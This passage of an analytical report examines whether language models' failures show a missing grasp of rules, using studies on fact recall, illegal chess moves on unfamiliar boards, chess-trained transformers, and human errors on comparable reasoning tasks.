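In all these cases, the claim that a model has a competence it failed to show is an inference. For simple facts, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, found a way to measure the gap between what a model knows and what it shows. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they compiled 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models on them.

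To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without extended reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight answers to either prompt were correct. To check recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (where did Oasis play first, and who first played at the Boardwalk). The model had to answer each of the four questions correctly most of the time.

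The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many facts from the least visited pages (94.5%) as from the most visited (99.5%), but it could recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

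The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counts as stored after a single success but as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 92% of the time, independently, would pass all four only 72% of the time. But recall was poor even under a more lenient test. GPT-5 could answer both questions in the original direction for only 83% of the facts it had stored, and both reversed questions for 74%. The reversed questions were no harder than the others when they were multiple choice, so the link between the two names was present in both directions.

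Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning lets a model work out an answer instead of remembering it. With reasoning, the models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but didn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Since each fact involves a single step, they think reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

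These figures measure how often a system fails despite having what it needs, for which this report earlier used an illustrative 20%. When Gemini 3 Pro has stored an obscure fact, it fails to recall it 37% of the time without reasoning and about 17% of the time with it. A model that hasn't stored the fact almost always fails without reasoning, and fails perhaps 80% to 95% of the time with it. A failure is therefore about 2.7 times as likely when the fact is missing as when it is stored if the model answers at once, and about 5 times as likely if it can reason first. These numbers don't carry over directly to rules, which a system has to apply as well as retrieve. But they show that even strong models often fail to recall what they have stored, especially when it is unfamiliar.

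### Controls that make a failure informative

The Tower of Hanoi shows how testers can rule out most of these causes in advance. They should first confirm that every problem has a solution and that the model can state the rule and apply it to an easy example. Passing this check proves little, but a model that fails it may have misunderstood the instructions, so its later errors are weak evidence of what it learned in training.

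A test of whether a model knows the rules should require only short answers. Instead of asking for the 1,023 moves that solve a 10-disk puzzle, a tester can show the model one position and ask whether a particular move is legal. Errors can't accumulate in a single answer, and a model that tends to cut long lists short won't fail for that reason. Since guessing gives the right answer half the time, the test needs many positions.

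The familiar and unfamiliar problems should also be equally difficult. Ten disks have 3^10 = 59,049 legal arrangements, and the shortest solution passes through only 1,024 of them. The other 98% obey the same rules but are much less likely to appear in published solutions. A tester can compare positions on the standard path with positions off it, using the same number of disks and the same answer length. If accuracy is lower off the path, the size of the puzzle can't be the reason.

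Each position should appear in more than one notation, such as lists of numbers and sentences about large and small disks, so that one format the model parses badly can't cause every failure.

Finally, the tester should raise the limit on the model's reasoning until accuracy stops improving, since a failure at a lower limit may only mean that the model had too little room to reason. It also helps to read some of the reasoning, which can show that the model declined the task or misread the position. If a model still judged moves correctly on the standard path but wrongly off it, the best explanation would be that it had learned the usual solution but not the rules for moving the disks.

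## Illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions

Chess suits the argument from failure because a tester can score legality separately from skill. The same rules decide legality in every position, and a player can check a move in a few steps: find the piece, confirm that it moves that way and that nothing blocks it, and make sure that the move does not leave the player's own king under attack. A system that carries out these steps may need more time in an unfamiliar position, but unfamiliarity alone should not lead it to break the rules.

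*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) applied this test to five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five made illegal moves far more often as the positions became less familiar.

### Familiar, near-familiar and random boards

The researchers prepared three sets of 500 positions. For the familiar set, they started from the opening position, worked forwards, and kept positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in a database of master play. These are standard openings such as the Ruy Lopez. For the near-familiar set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any position that appeared in the database. The remaining positions look like badly played openings, with nearly all the pieces still on the board.

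For the random set, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. They drew fewer pawns than a normal chess set contains, because pawn structure is a large part of what makes a position look familiar. They discarded positions where the game was already over and illegal positions where the side *not* to move was in check. There are so many possible positions that boards made this way are almost certainly absent from any training data.

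In each prompt, the researchers gave one position as a line of text and asked for the best move, with a justification of at most three sentences. They forbade tools and warned that an illegal move would count as a failure. They collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. They ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 at a moderate setting as well.

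| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, near-familiar | Illegal, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and an end square, such as e2e4, and the other figures are for moves in standard chess notation. The models gave their moves in both notations, and the pattern was the same in both. In standard notation, though, the GPT models at their lowest settings broke the rules on at least 70% of the random boards.

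GPT-3.5 is a poor case for the argument from failure, because it also broke the rules in most of the familiar positions. Gemini is the clearest case, with one illegal move in 500 familiar positions and 258 in 500 random ones. Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their most robust evidence and conclude that current models have not acquired a robust, general representation of chess.

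The results for GPT-5 complicate this conclusion. With moderate reasoning, it made no illegal moves on the familiar and near-familiar sets, and about four-fifths fewer on the random boards than at the minimal setting. It could hardly have applied rules it had never learned, so most of its illegal moves at the minimal setting must have had another cause, such as too little reasoning to work out the position. Pleiss and colleagues stress the illegal moves that remained. GPT-5 used an average of about 17,000 tokens on each random board, five times as many as on a familiar one, and they argue that this should have been enough because checking a move is a bounded task.

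### Most of the errors involve check

A player whose king is under attack is in check, and the only legal moves are to move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block its path. The player to move was in check in 270 of the 500 random positions (54%), but in only 17 of the near-familiar ones (3.4%) and 2 of the familiar ones (0.4%). Check was so common in the random positions because the pieces were scattered at random and check was ruled out only for the player who was not about to move.

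Positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 had the 57% share, but it made illegal moves on 99.3% of the boards with a check and 87.8% of those without. Since 54% of the boards had a check, a system that failed on every board would have about the same share. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had the 97% share, and it rarely made illegal moves when there was no check. It made about 59 on the 270 boards with a check (21.9%) and about 2 on the 230 without (0.9%).

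GPT-3.5's results are what one would expect of a system with no working model of the rules, but GPT-5's are not. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made legal moves on 228 of 230 random boards without a check, while GPT-3.5 did so on about one in eight. It is hard to see how GPT-5 could do this without keeping track of where the pieces were and how each could move.

A model of the rules that lacks only king safety could produce most of the observed pattern. A system that knew how every piece moves but never considered whether its own king was under attack would rarely make an illegal move in a normal opening, because king safety rules out very few moves there. If its king were in check, and only 4 of the 30 moves it considered dealt with the attack, choosing among the 30 at random would break the rules 87% of the time. On a set of boards where 54% have a check, it would therefore make illegal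 moves on about 47%, which is close to Gemini's 51.6%. The figures of 4 and 30 are invented, and Gemini may work quite differently, but the example shows that illegal moves could go from almost none to about half even if unfamiliarity itself had no effect.

Check doesn't explain the whole increase in illegal moves. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% in the near-familiar set to 51.7% in the random set. Pleiss and colleagues report a similar rise for every model, but for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning it was only from 0 illegal moves in 483 positions to 2 in 230. If two errors fell at random among those 713 positions, both would land in the random set about one time in ten, so this difference is weak evidence of a real increase.

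GPT-5 also doesn't seem simply ignorant of the rule. With moderate reasoning, it found a legal reply to about 78% of the checks on random boards and to all 17 in the near-familiar set. If its failure rate were the same in both sets, it would have only a 1.5% chance of getting all 17 right. Checks therefore appear to be harder for GPT-5 on random boards than in more ordinary positions. Unfamiliarity could be the cause, but checks on random boards may also be harder to spot or answer because the king often stands in the open, where queens, rooks and bishops can attack it from across the board.

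Pleiss and colleagues maintain that judging legality is no harder on their random boards. The procedure does have the same steps on every board, but a system that skips a step will make mistakes much more often on the random ones. To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester could compare positions with the king in check from real games and from random boards, matched by the number of attackers and legal replies. Pleiss and colleagues propose a similar comparison for future work, using rare positions that could arise in a game, matched by material and the number of legal moves.

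### Cut-off answers, board notation and the comparison engine

Claude's 72% illegal rate on the random boards includes many answers that contain no move. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. The prompt asked for only the formatted answer, but on 200 of the 500 boards Claude reasoned in prose first and reached the limit before finishing. The researchers counted a cut-off answer as illegal unless it provided a legal move, reasoning that Claude had disobeyed the instructions. About 197 of the 360 answers counted as illegal were unfinished. Without the cut-off answers, the illegal rate is 54.3%, or 163 of 300.

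Ignoring an instruction about format is a failure, but it has nothing to do with the rules of chess. Even if Claude would have finished every cut-off answer with a legal move, its true rate of illegal moves would be about 33%, still 15 times its rate on familiar positions. The cut-off answers therefore exaggerate the effect but don't explain all of it.

A larger doubt is whether the models read the boards correctly. The prompts described each board in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which lists the eight rows from top to bottom, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. A row written as 3r1q1k has three empty squares, a black rook, an empty square, a black queen, an empty square and the black king. A check along a row is fairly easy to see in this format, but to find one along a column or diagonal, a reader has to add up the digits in several rows to work out which squares line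 up. Pleiss and colleagues tried two notations for the models' moves but only one for the board. They acknowledge that the text for an unusual board may also break into less familiar tokens, but they consider depending on familiar tokens a failure to generalise in itself. That may be so, but a system could also make illegal moves because it misread the board, even if it applied the rules correctly to what it read.

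*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, provides some evidence that language models misread boards. When the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, the overall score of Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the benchmark's 50 tasks is to produce this list, but that task can account for less than 3 points of either gain. Both models still got most of the questions wrong, so misreading the board was only part of their difficulty.

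The same benchmark has 1,100 questions on basic rules, such as listing every legal move or naming the piece that gives check. GPT-5 with medium reasoning answered 97% correctly, which makes it even less likely that it doesn't know what a check is. But the positions came from real games and puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 makes mistakes on random boards because they are unfamiliar or because they are hard to read.

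In another kind of test, models must judge whether a position is possible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that language models refused to evaluate illegal positions in 44.2% to 96.0% of cases when the prompt told them to check legality first. Some of these positions were illegal because of a small detail in the notation, such as a castling right that the placement of the pieces ruled out, so a model could fail by overlooking a single character.

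Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine based on a neural network, which made no illegal moves on any board. This is a poor standard for the language models because ordinary program code supplies the legal moves at each step of the engine's search, so its network cannot choose an illegal one. The researchers' other comparison, a player that picks legal moves at random, is also given the rules. Neither comparison shows how often a system that had to learn the rules should be expected to break them. Human players would be a better comparison, but the researchers did not test any on these positions.

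Pleiss and colleagues are more cautious when they state the study's limits than when they draw conclusions about how models represent chess. They do not claim that unfamiliarity causes the errors, because the three sets of positions also differ in material, pawn structure and number of legal moves. Nor do they claim to have fully separated memory from generalisation. They say the results show that models fail to apply the rules robustly in unfamiliar positions. The data support this narrower claim for the models at their lowest reasoning settings. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the support comes almost entirely from positions in check.

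### A transformer trained only on chess

A much smaller network did far better on boards that its training data could not have contained. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The network received the board in the same notation that Pleiss and colleagues used. It chose from 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

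Before training, the researchers removed every board on which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens. They also removed every board on which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They made up less than half a percent of the data. Removing them ensured that the network was never trained on such a board. The researchers then tested it on these boards and on several kinds of position from outside normal chess.

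| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
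| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

These results are strong evidence that a transformer can learn movement rules that apply to boards absent from its training data. The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and made legal moves 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black.

The network's score of 96.5% on the Chess960 boards is weak evidence that it took the new arrangements into account. These starting positions shuffle the back row but leave the pawns in their usual places, so moving the queen's pawn two squares forward is always legal. The network made this move on 360 of the 959 boards, and a program that always made it would score 100%.

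The board full of knights is a better test of movement, but it doesn't test the rule the language models had most trouble with, against leaving one's own king in check. Black has only a king, so White cannot be in check or have a pinned piece, meaning one that would expose its own king to attack if it moved out of the way. In this respect, the most extreme boards in this study are easier than the random boards of Pleiss and colleagues.

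The puzzles with the removed kinds of board do test king safety. The network made four illegal moves on these 1,000 puzzles, all with a pinned piece. Of the boards, 342 had a pinned piece, so the network made an illegal move on only about 1% of those. Like most of GPT-5's illegal moves with moderate reasoning, these errors involved king safety. One possible reason is that this rule depends on more of the board than the others do. A system can check whether a knight can reach a square by looking at two squares, but to check whether the move exposes the king, it has to follow every line along which an enemy piece might attack. The network's illegal moves on the shuffled starting positions must have had some other cause, because no first move there can expose the king.

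### Legal moves and good moves

The quality of the transformer's moves fell much more than their legality. It still made legal moves on nine boards in ten, but its moves were about as good as random legal ones. With up to 15 knights and 4 rooks, White has perhaps 60 or 70 legal moves on average, by a rough count. A random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice between 1% and 2% of the time and fall among its top ten about 15% of the time. The transformer's moves did so 2.0% and 13.8% of the time.

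Bad moves in unfamiliar positions are therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a model of the rules. Counting how often a move matches Stockfish's first choice is also a flawed way to identify bad moves, because many opening moves are about equally good. The network's move matched that choice on only 23% of the shuffled starting positions, but it was among Stockfish's top ten on almost 89% of the Chess960 ones. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, which is partly why the network matched Stockfish much more often on them.

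Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of a move by how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns on familiar boards and 537 on random ones. With moderate reasoning, the averages fell to 9 and 186. On the random boards, none of the GPT models at their lowest settings chose better moves than a player picking legal moves at random.

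Some of this decline must come from the difficulty of the positions. Leela Chess Zero cannot make illegal moves and plays far better than any of these language models, yet its average loss ranged from 4 points on one of the three sets to 54 on another. Pleiss and colleagues treat move quality as the weaker part of their evidence. In their main comparison, they also scored each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 points, which is one reason most of the language models scored worse there than random legal play.

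### How far the two studies agree

Together, the studies suggest that a transformer can do more than reproduce positions it has seen or similar ones. The network of Mészáros and colleagues has the same basic design as a language model, and it followed the rules on boards missing from its training data. So the design of the network does not by itself explain why Claude or Gemini makes an illegal move on an unfamiliar board.

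This doesn't show that Claude or Gemini has learned the rules equally well. The chess transformer was trained on one task, using half a billion boards in the same notation as the test. A general language model has probably been trained on far more lists of moves than written-out boards, and chess is a tiny part of its training. Pleiss and colleagues also used stranger boards, with both sides' pieces placed at random, while the positions with a third queen come from real games and look normal apart from the extra piece. Testing the chess transformer on those random boards would show how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the tests, but nobody has done this yet.

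In both studies, the better systems mostly obeyed the rules for moving pieces, and their remaining mistakes involved the king's safety. This pattern could arise because a system's model of the rules is incomplete or inconsistent, or because the system has a complete model but sometimes fails to apply it. The rate of illegal moves doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Small changes that break chess models

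Two studies from 2026 examined how easily chess-trained models break the rules. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of a small language model to name the best move in a position, then tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate. The first version, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, made legal moves 98.5% of the time. The second, trained on about 55,000 positions from games between chess engines, did so 28.3% of the time, and the third, trained on both sets, 99.5%. Tang attributes the gap mainly to the kind of positions in the data. But the first version was also trained on about 240 times as many positions as the second, so the amount of data may matter just as much.

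Tang also tested ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained on chess games and writing about chess. Its chat version made legal moves on 76.3% of the puzzle positions. When Tang added a line to the prompt stating how many moves it would take to force checkmate, the figure fell to 66.3%. The extra line changes neither the board nor the rules, so a model that applied the rules consistently should have made legal moves just as often.

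Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for failures more systematically. They trained 24 small transformers on lists of chess moves, and those trained on the most data made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had each transformer play against a program that made only legal moves but steered towards positions where the transformer was most likely to break a rule.

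After familiar openings, this opponent forced an error in just under 40% of its games against a network trained on 16 million human games. It forced an error in 67% of games that began with ten random moves by each side, and in 86% of those that began with thirty. An opponent that moved at random caused an error in 11% of games after familiar openings and 50% after thirty random moves by each side. The errors include declaring the game over too soon.

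These rates are for whole games, so small errors add up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A network whose moves were legal 99% of the time would still break a rule in about 40% of 50-move games. The stronger opponent was searching for failures, so its results don't show how often a network would fail in ordinary play. But the rise after random openings is good evidence that the networks' ability to make legal moves depended on how familiar the position was, because it appeared even when the opponent was not looking for mistakes.

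The types of error varied with the training. Networks trained on random games had most trouble with king moves, while those trained on many human games by predicting the next move had most trouble with pawns. Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. All of them had learned from legal games under the same rules, so the gaps in what they learned seem to depend on how they were trained.

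Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from each network's final layer. In one set of games, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. Even so, about 80% of the illegal moves by the network trained on human games were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered, so the network had kept enough information to rule those moves out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the recovered boards play little part in choosing moves. However, their probes read only the last layer, and in the Othello experiments, changing the board in the middle of the network changed the moves. A chess network could likewise use its board in an earlier layer and make its mistakes after that.

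## Whether people fail in the same way

People also solve a problem in one form and get it wrong in another, even when the same rule governs both. According to the argument from parity, if such failures show that a machine has no model of the rules, they should show the same of people. Few critics of language models accept that conclusion. Those who don't must either explain why the same failure is weaker evidence when a person makes it or give up the premise that a system with a model of the rules would succeed.

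### Human errors on problems with the same structure

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known example in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Many choose A and 4, though nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

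In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox used cards with a drink on one side and a person's age on the other. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and most participants correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two tasks differ, since people test whether a rule is true in one and look for someone breaking it in the other. Still, anyone who applied the logic of "if" regardless of subject matter would solve both.

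Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon found a similar effect with the Tower of Hanoi in 1985. They disguised the three-disk puzzle as stories, including one about monsters who change the sizes of the globes they hold. Each story had the same possible states and moves as the original, but some versions took people 16 times as long to solve as others, on average. The researchers traced much of the difference to the effort of keeping the rules in mind while planning. These results concern time more than failure, but under a time limit, people who were still working on the slow versions would have been counted as failing.

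The closest human parallel to the illegal queen move is a 2013 finding by Gary Lupyan, described in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026). People who can state how to tell odd numbers from even ones are slow to judge that 798 is even, and often call it odd. Many who answer correctly still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Marcus gave little weight to a language model's correct statement about the queen because the model later broke the rule. By the same standard, we should give little weight to an adult's correct statement about even numbers.

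### Everyday problems for 142 people and 46 models

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Participants chose the outcome in some problems and the cause in others. In January 2025 they gave 142 people 55 problems each, and they later tested 46 language models.

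People answered 71% of the problems correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, but 79% of the time when an expected change didn't happen. They were also better at compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%), though turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either.

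The researchers sorted the problems into 22 groups by subject and type of question. For each group, they compared human accuracy with how strongly gemma-4-12b, a Google model, favoured the right answers. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. This is the best case, since no other model fitted the human data as well. Some groups may also be harder for any system. Problems about directions, for example, often take more steps than problems about spilled water. Within groups, the match was only moderate, but it appeared across the models.

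The strongest models were more accurate than people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their errors resembled human errors less closely than those of less accurate models did.

To check whether people had been careless, the researchers tested a second group, reported as 70 people in one place and 49 in another. They repeated questions that participants had answered wrongly and asked for a written justification. A wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.84, and some participants defended their mistakes. Random lapses would not produce the same errors twice. The exact figure is hard to interpret, though, because the comparison also requires repeating questions that people had first answered correctly, and the description of the design doesn't mention doing this.

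Another experiment shows this more clearly because it changed only one word. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the word was "stew" instead, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. Careless guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers in both cases.

Even so, the stew answer is weak evidence that people misunderstand heat. Writers rarely mention a stove for no reason, and people usually heat stew on one, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to cook it. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. If a language model says the stew gets warmer, that is also weak evidence that it misunderstands heat.

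### Structure and content inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the human-like answers. They studied attention heads, which they call neurons. These are the components of a transformer that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of". They wrote three more that changed only the content, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain, and kept the same answer.

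The researchers ran a model on a variant of a problem, with either the relations or the content changed, and recorded the output of one attention head. They then ran the model on the original problem, replaced that head's output with the recorded one, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They classed a head as structure-sensitive if outputs recorded with changed relations caused the larger shift, and as content-sensitive if outputs recorded with changed content did.

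The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads, so they encode abstract structure to some degree. But the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get right. When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b, the match with human answers weakened quickly. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off heads chosen at random. The pattern held when they combined results from 15 models, and on the problems that differed only in an object such as coffee or stew.

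Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns. They do not conclude that the models lack world models or that people cannot form them. The evidence for the role of content is good, but switching off heads is a crude test. The content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers, where switching them off disturbs more of the later processing, while the random heads came from anywhere else in the network. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off the random ones. Some of the lost resemblance to people may therefore reflect general damage.

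The result fits a system that has some of the structure it needs, but many of whose answers depend on content. We can't tell whether people work the same way, because nobody can switch off parts of a participant's brain. The researchers did not examine the internals of the two most accurate models, so those models may also work differently.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

On some tasks, people cope with unfamiliar versions much better than language models have. In one such task, the solver is told that *abcd* changes to *abce* and must say what *ijkl* should change to. Most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed college students on most types of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test using alphabets with up to 20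 letters moved, and invented alphabets of symbols. The solver could see the new alphabet throughout.

On simple puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 45%. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles. When the second string also differed in some way, for example by running backwards, people solved 36% and GPT-4 27%. With three such differences, the figures were 26% and 20%.

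Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, also tested children aged seven to nine. The study used five simple puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same puzzles in Greek letters and in a list of symbols. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
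| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children are the most informative comparison. With the ordinary alphabet, they did about as well as, or worse than, three of the four models, but their scores didn't drop when the letters changed. So a low score with symbols can't simply reflect weak ability at these puzzles.

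Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets also test counting. To find the letter two places after another in a shuffled alphabet, a solver must work out positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly stated the interval between two letters in such an alphabet only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles by itself, but performed at roughly the human level when it could write and run code, which it used only to convert letters into positions. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%.

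This is strong evidence that counting caused most of GPT-4's failures on those puzzles, but it doesn't explain every result. Stevenson and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 was about equally good at naming the neighbours of a letter or symbol in all three of their alphabets, yet its puzzle scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits in which the solver fills a blank by continuing the pattern. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Moving the blank doesn't involve a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine checks. GPT-4 may have done better when the blank was in the last place because filling it is much like continuing a text.

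All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Stevenson and colleagues also limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room to work through a puzzle. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that Llama 3.1 70B did worse the further an alphabet departed from the usual order. Reasoning models may do much better, because *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work finding that explicit reasoning is what reliably gets models to count letters correctly. But there seems to be no published test of reasoning models on the altered alphabets, so the human advantage is established only for older models.

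### Similar scores with different causes

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters got right. The paper presents this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done well on all the problems. But people and models can find the same problems hard for different reasons. An ambiguous question, for example, could mislead both even if they reason differently.

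Comparing the kinds of mistakes people and models make can show differences that an overall error rate would hide. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared genuine riddles, which need an inventive reading, with questions that look like riddles but have a plain literal answer. People typically erred by taking a genuine riddle literally, while models tended to invent a clever answer to a plain question. People used inventive reasoning on 63.3% of the genuine riddles and 11.6% of the plain questions, and adjusted their approach more than the models did.

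People and models also made different errors on the letter puzzles. Given that *ab* changes to *ac*, a solver may change *gh* to *gc*, copying the letter *c* instead of moving *h* one place along the alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues found that adults and children never gave this kind of answer, but it made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's. It follows a defensible rule, so it doesn't show that a model has no grasp of the puzzle. Webb and colleagues found that human and model errors were more alike when GPT-4 could run code. About 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in earlier work.

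### Time, paper and the idealised human

Critics can also reply that people often correct themselves when they have time to think or paper to write on. People rely on written methods for long arithmetic and on diagrams for logic. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that someone who gets a direction wrong can reconsider and see the mistake, though they did not test this. In their retest, people often repeated their error when they saw a question again, but nobody had told them that their first answer was wrong.

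If the ability to recover is evidence of competence in people, it should be evidence in machines too. Reasoning models use written steps much as people use paper, and GPT-5 made about 80% fewer illegal moves on random chess boards when it was allowed to reason more. Testers should compare models that must answer at once with people who must do the same, and let models write out their reasoning if people are given paper.

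In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner defines anthropofabulation as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. The picture comes from introspection and common sense, which make people seem to reason without prejudice, know their own motives and need little help from their surroundings. The term comes from research on animals, where scientists have compared human infants sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers through plastic screens.

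Buckner finds the same bias in criticism of neural networks. Image classifiers sometimes give a confident label to a picture that looks meaningless to people. But the classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the picture merely resembles a dog or a bird. When researchers made people choose from a list too, those people could predict the network's labels with high accuracy.

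Studies that compare people with models should test both under the same conditions, which the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues did not do. Models won't always do better in such tests. Lewis and Mitchell found that people were more reliable than the models on simple puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets. Their comparison may be unfair in how it treats counting or reasoning time, but it measures human performance instead of assuming that people never make mistakes.

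### What human error rates do to the argument

We can use human results to quantify how much parity weakens premise 2. Suppose that people have a model of the rules and that a machine with such a model would fail as often as they do. Then the likelihood ratio from one failure, in favor of the machine lacking a model, is at most 1 divided by the human failure rate.

| Problem | People who fail | Highest possible ratio |
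|---|---|---|
| Stew on the table | Over 99% | 1.01 |
| Letter strings with one added difference | 64% | 1.6 |
| Coffee on the table | 21% | 4.8 |
| Simple letter strings in symbols (adults) | 11% | 9 |

A machine's mistake about the stew is therefore almost no evidence that it lacks a model of the rules, while a mistake on a simple string of symbols could be fairly strong evidence. Parity weakens the argument from failure mainly on problems that people also get wrong. The ceilings assume that a machine with a model of the rules would make mistakes as often as a person does, but a machine that never tires might make fewer, and one that counts badly might make more.

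Someone can avoid these limits by denying that people have a model of the rules either. Human failure rates would then be no evidence of how often a system with such a model would fail. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must give up the contrast between human understanding and machine pattern matching, which draws many supporters to the argument from failure.

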